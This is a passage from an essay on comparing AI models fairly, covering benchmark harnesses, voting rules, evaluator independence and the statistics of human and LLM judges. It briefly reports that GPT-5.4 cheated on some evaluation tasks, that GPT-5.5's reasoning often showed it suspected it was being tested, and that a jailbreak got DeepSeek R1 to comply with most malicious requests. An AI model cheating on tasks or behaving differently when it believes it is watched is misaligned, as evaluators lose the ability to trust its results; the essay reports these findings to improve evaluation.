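The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. The harness changes the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so 99.9% is the best of six single runs, and small differences in that column may be due to chance. In the Standard column, oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

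ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" figure for comparing developers. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%, compared with 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison slightly favors Astra, because ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, and Astra scored 54.8% at that setting.

In July, OpenAI had argued for the other harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI trains its models with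 these features and uses them in its own products, so a score without them understates what customers get.

Chollet largely accepted this. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are open to every customer. He said that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

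Treating models identically isn't neutral if it removes something one model depends on. But an Adapter score is only useful for choosing between models if the rivals have one too, and Willison noted at Astra's launch that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Other models might gain just as much from better software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

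The supplier should therefore test both candidates under both conditions. Suppose A scores 60 in common software and 95 with its developer's settings, while B scores 65 and 80. B is better if the supplier plans to run the model in its own harness, and A is better if it plans to use the developer's memory features. If the supplier averaged the scores, it would get 77.5 for A and 72.5 for B, and would buy A in either case.

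### Quoting the flattering figure

Separate tables give a vendor more numbers to choose from. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the Adapter run at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage by its admission, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The correct comparison was already impressive, with Astra at 62.7% and Sol at 7.8% on the same harness.

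Evaluators can contribute to the confusion. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, saying that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. That result comes from the Adapter harness, which Kamradt doesn't mention in the quotation. In its own article, ARC Prize names the harness and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, meaning an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

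Even if each leaderboard published one merged score, vendors could still choose which leaderboard's score to quote. Tying each figure to its label would help more. ARC Prize already allows its "Verified" badge only beside verified scores, and it could also require anyone who uses the badge to quote the scores from both harnesses.

### When the rule picks the winner

Merging can also produce a winner that the graders never agreed on. Suppose three graders rank three candidates:

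- Grader 1: A, then B, then C
- Grader 2: B, then C, then A
- Grader 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three graders prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so each candidate loses to another. If the supplier compares two candidates first and then matches the winner against the third, the result depends on which two it compares first.

| First comparison | Second comparison | Final winner |
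|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The candidate that sits out the first comparison always wins, so whoever draws up the schedule picks the model.

Other rules can't settle it. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes several that evaluators apply to rankings by AI judges, including the Borda count, which awards points for each position, and the Copeland method, which subtracts a candidate's pairwise losses from its wins. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, each candidate gets 3 Borda points. Each also has one win and one loss, for a Copeland score of 0. The supplier would then need a tie-break. Alphabetical order would make A win, as would counting grader 1 twice.

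A tie like this can hide a biased grader. Suppose grader 1 comes from A's family and would have ranked B above A without that bias. B would then have beaten both rivals by two graders to one and led the Borda count with 4 points. Instead, the bias moved A up one place, and the merged table shows a three-way tie. With the rankings side by side, the supplier can see that A's only first place comes from a grader in its own family.

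Real comparisons may not often contain cycles. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found none in the task it audited, where Claude beat every other model. On its clean data subset, Bradley–Terry, Borda and a third rule all gave the same ranking. The study recommends checking for faulty metrics before blaming a disagreement on the voting rule, although it predicts that cycles will be more likely among larger and more varied sets of models.

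In a merged ranking, adding a third model can also change the order of two others, even when there is no cycle. Some leaderboards use the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, averaged over all the tasks. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five, so A leads by 60% to 40%. B's developer then enters an older model, C, which comes last on the three tasks where A beats B but finishes between B and A on the other two. A stays at 60%, but B rises to 70% and takes first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that counting the tasks on which A beats B avoids this problem, because the count doesn't involve any other model. However, these counts can form a cycle.

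### Splitting Arena's votes by language

A public leaderboard also merges many people's tastes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them from *f* to *a*. In another, tastes are mixed and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Bradley–Terry gives both populations the same ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. This suits everyone in the second population, but in the first, the top three models are the ones that 40% of users like least.

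The proposed remedy is to require local stability. A top three fails this test if more than a third of users prefer the same excluded model to all three of its members. In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all three, so the top three fails, which is a reason to include *f*.

Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, also worked on *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split real votes from Arena by the language of the user's prompt. For the five pairs of models that language groups disagreed about most, two different groups chosen at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. For example, users writing in other languages preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall.

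Their method picks a lottery, meaning a share for each model, instead of a single winner. For each language *k*, the margin *M* is model *i*'s wins over model *j* minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons between them. In its most cautious form, a robust lottery chooses the shares *p* that give the best result for the worst-served language against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_p \; \min_{k,\,j} \; \sum_i p_i\, M^{(k)}_{ij}$$

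With all the votes pooled, an ordinary lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a 100% chance of being chosen. In the January version of the study, Khalaf and colleagues report that the robust lottery gave 36.3% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% to DeepSeek R1, 27.4% to an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% to Claude Opus 4. On votes the researchers had held back, protecting the worst-served group raised that group's win rate and slightly lowered the best-served group's.

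The experimental Maverick, which got more than a quarter of the mixture, is presumably the version Meta customised to please Arena's voters. Splitting the votes by group shows whose preferences the pooled ranking overrode, but it can't correct for a model that appeals to voters in every group for the wrong reasons.

The most cautious form is also unaffected by the size of each group. Suppose 80% of the supplier's customers write in English and prefer A by 60% to 40%, and 20% write in Polish and prefer B by 70% to 30%. A wins the pooled vote with 54%, but the robust lottery gives A a weight of one third and B two thirds. The lottery's win rate against each group's favourite is then 43.3%. If the supplier had bought only A, the rate among Polish speakers would have been 30%. Khalaf and colleagues include a setting that keeps the mix of groups closer to the real one, but someone has to choose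 its value.

The supplier could do better than a lottery because it knows which language a customer is using. With only the two separate rankings, it could send English questions to A and Polish ones to B, and each group would get the model it prefers.

### Choosing one model from several rankings

Running two models costs more than running one, and most buyers want a single contract, so they still have to choose. A director might object that separate rankings only postpone that decision, and that whoever makes it will merge them anyway using unwritten weights, which would be worse than a published total. The supplier should therefore publish a rule for choosing a model from the rankings before the test.

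| Candidate | Accuracy | Harmful answers in 400 | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | £16,000 |
| B | 80% | 2 | £6,000 |
| C | 84% | 1 | £9,000 |
| D | 82% | 3 | £12,000 |

The least controversial rule is to remove any model that is worse than another on every criterion. This rules out D, because C is more accurate, less harmful and cheaper. The robust lottery similarly gives no share to a model that does worse than another against every opponent in every group. But removing D still leaves three candidates, and the result depends on the list of criteria. If someone adds speed and D is the fastest, the rule no longer excludes it.

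Another rule sets minimum standards and lets one criterion decide among the models that pass. If the supplier requires 82% accuracy and no more than two harmful answers, A and C pass, and C wins on price. A low price therefore can't make up for too many harmful answers. But the threshold matters as much as a weight would. A minimum of 80% accuracy would make B the winner, and a minimum of 86% would make A the winner. A model that scores just below the threshold is also excluded, even if the shortfall is due to chance. A score near 82% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so a model whose true accuracy is exactly 82% would fail about half the time.

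Weights fixed in advance avoid abrupt jumps in the result and take account of how far apart the models are. With 70% on accuracy and 30% on cost, scored against a £40,000 budget, C gets 82.05, B 81.5 and A 81.0. But this total leaves out harmful answers, and if the supplier included them, a model's low price could offset a dangerous mistake.

The rules work better together. The supplier can set a minimum standard for harm, remove any model that is worse than another on everything, and price the remaining differences where it can. With 100,000 questions a month and £4 per wrong answer, as before, the full monthly cost is £56,000 for A, £73,000 for C and £86,000 for B. The supplier should buy A, even though C won under both the 82% threshold and the 70% weight.

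The person who applies the rule should not be the person who produced the rankings. If the project manager does both, she can adjust a ranking until it supports the model she wants, and nobody will see that the ranking and her choice conflicted. If her team instead gives every table to a director who took no part in the grading, the director has to follow the rule or write down why not. The director will know less than she does about what customers ask and may rely on her explanation of the tables, so she should explain how her team measured each criterion but not recommend a model.

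## Human review, and what makes it independent

The director who picks the model still has to trust the project manager's grades, unless someone outside her team checks them. Buyers and sellers both like to call such a reviewer independent, but independence has five parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

| Part of independence | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| No financial stake in a candidate | The reviewer earns more if A wins |
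| No part in building a candidate | The reviewer likes A's answers because they helped to shape them |
| No knowledge of which model wrote which answer (blinding) | The reviewer's opinion of a developer affects the grade |
| Freedom to publish | Buyers see only the reports that suit the seller |
| Enough access to check the work | The reviewer sees a summary and takes the rest on trust |

Suppose the developer of model A pays a consultant £20,000 to grade 400 pairs of answers from A and a rival, B, without telling her which model wrote which answer. She may want more work from the developer, but she can't easily favour A if she doesn't know which answers are A's. Even with this blinding, the developer can choose questions that suit A or withhold her report if B wins. An unpaid academic who sees the models' names gains nothing from either result, but he may judge A's answers more generously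 if he admires its developer.

Blinding can also fail, because models have recognisable habits and sometimes name themselves. The supplier can delete the names and put all the answers in one format. To test whether that worked, it can ask each reviewer, after the grading, to guess which model wrote which answer in 100 pairs. A reviewer who couldn't tell the models apart would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time.

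### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch was free to publish any model's score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only later, before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Even then, Epoch didn't say who owned the problems.

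Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor complained that nobody had told the contractors in December either, and said most had thought the questions and answers would stay fully private. Epoch accepted much of the criticism. Its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and it promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

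In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that withholding the 50 solutions was not enough, because OpenAI would still own the statement of every problem. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, since a company that has a problem can pay a mathematician to solve it. Epoch partly met this objection in Tier 4, a later and harder set, by withholding both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on the withheld problems with its scores on the others.

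| Set | What OpenAI could see | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | All 290 problems, 237 solutions | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 of 48 problems, with their solutions | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five were among the 20 held out. So there is no sign that access raised OpenAI's scores. But with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to +25 points. A holdout this small would reveal memorisation of the answer key, but it could easily fail to detect a 5-point advantage, which may be enough to decide first place.

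FrontierMath's worst fault, errors in its problems, had nothing to do with who paid for it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June correction addressed errors in 42% of them. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected set are public, so outsiders can't check the others. The supplier could avoid this problem by showing its 400 questions to one outside expert under a confidentiality agreement.

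### Test makers that also sell training data

Some companies, such as Scale AI with its SEAL leaderboard, rank models on private questions and also sell training data to the developers of those models. Private questions are harder to leak, and these companies can afford expert graders. But their best customers are the developers whose models they rank, and someone choosing a model who can't see the questions has little chance of noticing if the rankings favor a customer.

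The ranking can favour a customer even if everyone is honest. Suppose a test company's experts write 20,000 example answers for the developer of model A, which trains A on them. The same experts later grade A and model B without knowing which is which. They prefer A because it has learned to write as they do. This is preference leakage with people in place of an LLM judge, and neither blinding nor a rule against owning shares prevents it.

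The supplier should ask the test company for a list of its customers, and ask whether any grader has written training data for either candidate. If the company won't answer, the supplier can have unconnected experts regrade 200 of the pairs. If A wins 60% with the company's graders and 50% with the others, the connection probably matters, although the difference could also arise because one group knows more about energy bills.

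### Licences that forbid testing

Even an independent reviewer needs permission to test a system. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a law school that was about to buy a licence for an AI platform when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance on its staff. It got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the seller may have included the clause by default.

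The supplier should therefore read both licences before it plans its test. If A's licence forbids publishing test results and B's allows it, only B's failures will become public, even if the grading was fair.

US federal agencies have firmer rules. As Ho and colleagues explain, guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in conditions that resemble real use. Agencies must also make sure their contracts don't prevent this testing. An independent reviewer inside the agency must look for gaps in its assessment of the system's risks and benefits. The reviewer has no tie to the seller, but works for an agency whose managers may already have decided they want the system.

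### The US government's test of DeepSeek

A government can test models without taking a developer's money, but it may still want one side to win. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones and concluded that DeepSeek's were behind on performance, cost and security. When the Center used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Center is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

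The evaluation can be criticised because the Center's own department had an interest in the result and the Center chose the criteria. One criterion was how often a model repeated the Chinese government's narratives, and the Center ran no matching test for American ones. In its defence, a motive doesn't make a measurement wrong, and an American agency has good reason to care about Chinese propaganda. The security result is the most convincing part, because the gap is so wide and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the jailbreak test. The overall verdict depends more on the choice of criteria, and repeating the tests wouldn't reveal bias in that choice.

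### Current rules and promises

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, publishes principles that address most of the five parts and expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Some companies pay SecureBio to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result, and SecureBio discloses in its public reports whether it was paid. Developers see a report in advance and may mark confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some tasks secret from everyone outside the organisation, and publishes its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate.

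These are good rules, but SecureBio helped write the standard and decides for itself whether it has complied. A company that dislikes a report can also choose a more lenient evaluator next time, even though the payment for that report didn't depend on its result. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest accrediting evaluators and having brokers arrange their work with AI companies. If a broker assigned the evaluators, they would have less incentive to please the developer, because it could no longer choose among them. A simpler option is for the supplier to pay the reviewer itself.

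OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about method and access. It asks evaluators to say whether a test compares models, estimates the most one model can do, or assesses safeguards, and to report how they checked for cheating, contamination, refusals and broken questions. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, have had access to its models' reasoning traces (records of their intermediate reasoning) since GPT-5.

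This kind of access can change a conclusion. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which human review of the runs found that the model had cheated on some tasks it appeared to have solved. Excluding those successes cut its estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. When Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, which makes the good behaviour less reassuring.

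The playbook doesn't cover who pays the evaluator or who may publish. It recommends that evaluators run at least a baseline of OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which is reasonable because customers use it. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as the shared harness for comparing coding systems from different developers, which would run every rival's system in software built by a competitor. An evaluator with real autonomy would be free to use another harness instead of Codex or alongside it.

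In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. Embedding could solve the problem of access, since someone inside the company can see far more than someone with a login, but it may make other parts of independence harder. An evaluator who spends two years beside a development team may come to share its views, and may learn things that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing. The pledges will do more for independence if someone other than the company pays the evaluators and if they can publish a finding over the company's objection.

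Legal requirements are weaker so far, at least in California. The state's 2025 act on frontier AI requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any.

### What people add to a panel of machines

Human grades are slow to collect, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that disagreements between graders make them hard to reproduce. But people can catch a bias that every LLM judge on a panel shares, provided they don't have it themselves.

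That requires the reference grades to come from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports how well judges agreed with reference scores for 54 directories of code, but it discloses that human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure agreement between machines.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares LLM judges with people on three collections of short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had labelled every item, which showed how their answers split, for example 60% for the first answer, 30% for the second and 10% for the third. The paper measures how closely the votes of 32 LLM judges matched these splits, and how many randomly chosen people would have matched them equally closely.

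The 32 models were as informative as 2.3 people on one collection, 3.8 on another and 3.4 on the third. A few people make a noisy sample, but their errors tend to cancel out, whereas the models kept making the same errors. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the projected limits were only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. If the supplier wants to know how its customers would divide over two replies, asking four of them may be as informative as asking 32 models. The result doesn't apply to questions of fact, such as which tariff is correct, because the price list settles that whatever most people believe.

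### How much graders agree

The simplest statistic is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and it can be very misleading. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85%. They would agree on 82% if they passed answers at random at that rate, so kappa is only 0.17. If each passed half the answers instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

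Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of graders, and for scores as well as verdicts:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is how much graders differ on the same answer, and *D*ₑ is how much scores differ when paired without regard to the answer. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance gives 0. Suppose a reviewer scores three answers 7, 8 and 9, and an LLM judge scores them 4, 5 and 6. With the usual squared differences, *D*ₒ is 9 and *D*ₑ is 7, so alpha is −0.29, which is worse than chance. The graders disagree only because the reviewer is three points more lenient on every answer. They rank the answers identically and would choose the same model.

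Experts often disagree about open-ended answers. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the two trained researchers agreed on about two thirds of the pairs. A judge that agreed with one of them two thirds of the time would be doing about as well as the other researcher. Disagreement can mean that the answers are nearly equal, that the criteria are vague, or that the experts want different things. The supplier can have two people grade the same 100 pairs, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rubric where it was unclear, and test it on 100 new pairs. If they still disagree, the supplier should report that rather than press them to agree.

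### Correcting machine grades with a human sample

People can't grade 10,000 answers, but they can grade a random few hundred and measure how wrong the judge is. The method is called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the estimate of a model's true pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average grade on the *N* answers that only the judge graded. The second is the average difference between the human grade *s* and the judge's grade *s̃* on the *n* answers that both graded. Suppose the supplier's judge grades 10,000 answers from each candidate, and people and the judge both grade another 400 from each.

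| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 10,000 answers | 86% | 84% |
| Judge's pass rate on the 400 shared answers | 85% | 83% |
| Reviewers' pass rate on the same 400 | 79% | 82% |
| Correction | −6 points | −1 point |
| Corrected pass rate | 80% | 83% |

The judge put A ahead by 2 points, but the correction puts B ahead by 3. The supplier needs a human-reviewed sample of outputs from both models, because a correction measured only on B would have lowered A's score by just 1 point and left A ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one because the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model and fail for the other.

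B's 3-point lead doesn't yet show that it is the better model. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on about a tenth of the answers, the lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Halving that error would take roughly four times as many human grades, and more machine grades would barely change it.

A judge can need different corrections for different models even if it favours none of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and rejects only 70% of wrong ones. A model with a true pass rate of 60% scores 69%, and one with a true pass rate of 95% scores about 92%, so the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 23. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true pass rate of about 86%.

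### The most that machine grades can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labour this kind of correction can replace. With pass-or-fail grades and random sampling, the most that machine grades can do is multiply the value of each human grade by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine grades. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 8% of A's shared answers and wrongly failed 2%. Then ρ² is about 0.46, and τ is about 1.85. The supplier's 400 human grades could never be worth more than about 740, even with a million machine grades beside them.

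Their main theorem covers the case that buyers of new models usually face. If the judge agrees with the correct grade no more often than the candidate succeeds, ρ² can't exceed one half and τ can't exceed 2, so a supplier that needs 1,000 human grades without a judge will need at least 500 with one. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the saving was usually smaller. With pass-or-fail grades, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

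The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, as it is when the judge can look up the tariff, the judge can be more reliable than the candidate and the saving can be larger. When Dorner and colleagues had the judge give a confidence level instead of a plain pass or fail, the saving grew, but it stayed below a factor of two for candidates stronger than the judge or about as strong. The models in these tests are now old, but that matters less than usual because the theorem concerns the judge's ability relative to the candidate's, and a buyer of the newest model can't use a judge a generation ahead of it.

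Dorner and colleagues also show that even a judge that agrees with the correct grades 90% of the time can misstate a model's pass rate by up to 10 points in either direction. If A's true pass rate is 80% and B's is 85%, such a judge could give A 90% and B 75%, ranking the worse model higher.

In an extreme case, the ranking reverses. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the supplier uses those answers as the answer key. A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, a candidate scores only by making the same mistake. A does this 15 times and scores 95, while B does it 10 times and scores 90. B is the better model, but it ranks lower because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong.

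### Testing the grader and the candidates together

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduces a statistical framework that evaluates the judge and the candidates in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set it out in full. Leaving out some details, each score comes from a hidden quantity

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{grader}) + \beta_2(\text{model}) + \beta_3(\text{grader},\text{model})$$

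The terms correspond to leniency, quality and the interaction between grader and candidate. The analysis also estimates cut-points that turn φ into a score from 1 to 10, so it doesn't assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. It is Bayesian and gives a range of likely values for each term.

In one worked example, two models answer 50 questions each, and a human expert and an LLM judge grade all the answers. The analysis shows that the judge is stricter than the expert and that model A is better than model B. When a second judge from B's family is added, each judge appears to favour its own family, but the ranges overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed. In another example, alpha is below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. Removing each grader's average leniency raises agreement substantially, much as it would for the reviewer and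 judge who were always three points apart.

All these data are simulated, so the examples show what the method can detect, not how biased real judges are. The framework also can't determine who is right when people and machines disagree. The researchers suggest treating the human scores as the reference, but its reliability depends on how well those people judge.

The supplier could also follow Dubois and colleagues' recommendation to decide how small a difference must be before it no longer matters. Their usual limit, 0.18 on the log-odds scale, would turn an even chance into about 54.5%. The supplier would accept a judge only if the whole estimated range for its bias fell within the limit. A range that includes zero but extends past the limit may just mean that the judge graded too few answers.

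### Length and style, scarce experts, and deference

Human reviewers have biases too. Arena's voters liked the chatty version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for them, and the human graders in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study gave longer answers higher scores. A correction based on human grades would carry these preferences into the result. The supplier can have one reviewer read the reply as plain text and check the tariff and the deadline against company records, while customers say whether they understood it. It can also include the difference in length in the analysis, as the British framework allows, and check whether A still leads.

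Experts are also hard to find, and getting the same ones again is harder. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions that relied on human evaluators, says that a new group would give different scores and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. The supplier can keep the old answers and have new reviewers regrade 50 of them. If the new reviewers score these answers half a point lower than the original reviewers did, the supplier can adjust for the difference, but it still won't know whether the new group favours one model.

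The supplier can also focus human review on the answers where the judges are least reliable, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of all answers. Suppose two LLM judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers check 200 disputed answers and 200 undisputed ones. They find that the main judge was wrong on 30% of the disputed answers and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. Pooling the 400 answers without weighting them would give 16%. The workload is manageable, since two people who each grade 400 answers from each of two models, at two minutes an answer, need about 53 hours in total.

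Reviewers who see an AI judge's verdict may accept it without question, especially late in the day, so they should record their own grade first. If the supplier then shows them the judge's reasons, it should keep the grades from before and after and note who changed their mind. It can also measure deference by including some verdicts it knows are false and counting how many of them the reviewers accept. When an AI flags errors for people to confirm, as in Epoch's review of FrontierMath, the reviewers should also check a random sample of what it didn't flag, because otherwise they will miss the errors that the AI missed.

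Deference does the most damage in the sample used to correct the judge's scores. Suppose reviewers see the judge's verdicts and accept them on half of the answers where they would otherwise have disagreed. The correction for A shrinks from 6 points to 3, and the correction for B from 1 point to half a point. A then scores 83% and B 83.5%, which cuts B's lead from 3 points to half a point. The judge also appears to agree more with human experts, because the reviewers deferred to it.

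## Rotating evaluators and comparing their verdicts

People can grade only a sample of a large test, so LLM judges still grade most of it. The supplier can limit any one judge's influence by using several. Suppose it has five judges for its 400 questions, with one from candidate A's model family, one from candidate B's and three from neither.

| Method | How it works | Verdicts needed for two candidates | Other costs |
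|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Each question goes to one judge in turn, which grades both answers | 800 | Nobody learns how another judge would have graded the same answer |
| Full panel | Every judge grades every answer | 4,000 | Five times the bill |
| Recusal | No judge grades its own family | 3,200 with a full panel, 800 with rotation | The candidates face different judges |
| Replication | A second organisation repeats the test | At least 800 more | More staff, another harness, and access to both models |

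### How much one judge can move a score

Zhu and colleagues developed a form of rotation, CyclicJudge, and worked out when it beats the alternatives. They describe one candidate's scores as

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here μ is the average score the whole panel would give the candidate, and the other terms are deviations from it. Question *i* may be easier or harder than most (α), and the model may answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next (β). Judge ℓ may be more or less generous to this candidate than the panel as a whole (γ), and ε covers everything else. By definition, the γs of the whole panel add up to zero.

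Suppose the evaluator draws *K* judges at random from a panel of *P*, and all of them grade *m* answers to each of *n* questions. The variance of the candidate's average score (the square of its standard deviation) is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

More questions shrink the first three terms, but the last contains neither *n* nor *m*. It comes from the luck of drawing generous or strict judges. Each judge's γ has a variance of σ²ᵧ. Because the γs add up to zero, drawing a generous judge leaves a slightly stricter group to draw from, so any two drawn judges have a covariance of −σ²ᵧ/(*P* − 1). The average of *K* judges therefore has the variance

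$$\frac{1}{K^2}\left[K\sigma_\gamma^2 - \frac{K(K-1)\,\sigma_\gamma^2}{P-1}\right] = \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

With one judge, this is the full σ²ᵧ. With the whole panel, it is zero.

Zhu and colleagues estimated each term on MT-Bench, using five models that answered its 80 general questions and judged the answers. These figures are for the answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five models.

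| Source of variation | Variance of a single score | Contribution to the average (80 questions, one answer each, one judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.019 |
| Luck of the answer | 0.266 | 0.003 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Everything else | 1.486 | 0.019 |

The choice of judge accounts for 96% of the variance in Qwen's average score, and more than 94% for each of the other models. Testing Qwen on 8,000 questions instead of 80 would cut that variance only from 0.988 to 0.947.

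Much of the judge term is leniency, which cancels if the same judge grades both candidates, so it doesn't follow that 94% of the difference between two models is bias. In the scores Zhu and colleagues report, changing the judge typically moves Gemini 3 Flash's score by about 0.66 points, but its lead over GPT-5.2 by only about 0.25. That is still enough to decide first place, because Gemini led GPT-5.2 by 0.03 points on the panel's average.

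### Why taking turns works

An evaluator that can make *B* judge calls per question for each candidate can use them in three ways. The formulas below leave out the question term, which is the same for all three. The last column uses Qwen's figures with 80 questions.

| Strategy | What five calls buy | Variance | For Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | One answer, which all five judges grade | $(P\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(nB)$ | 0.0070 |
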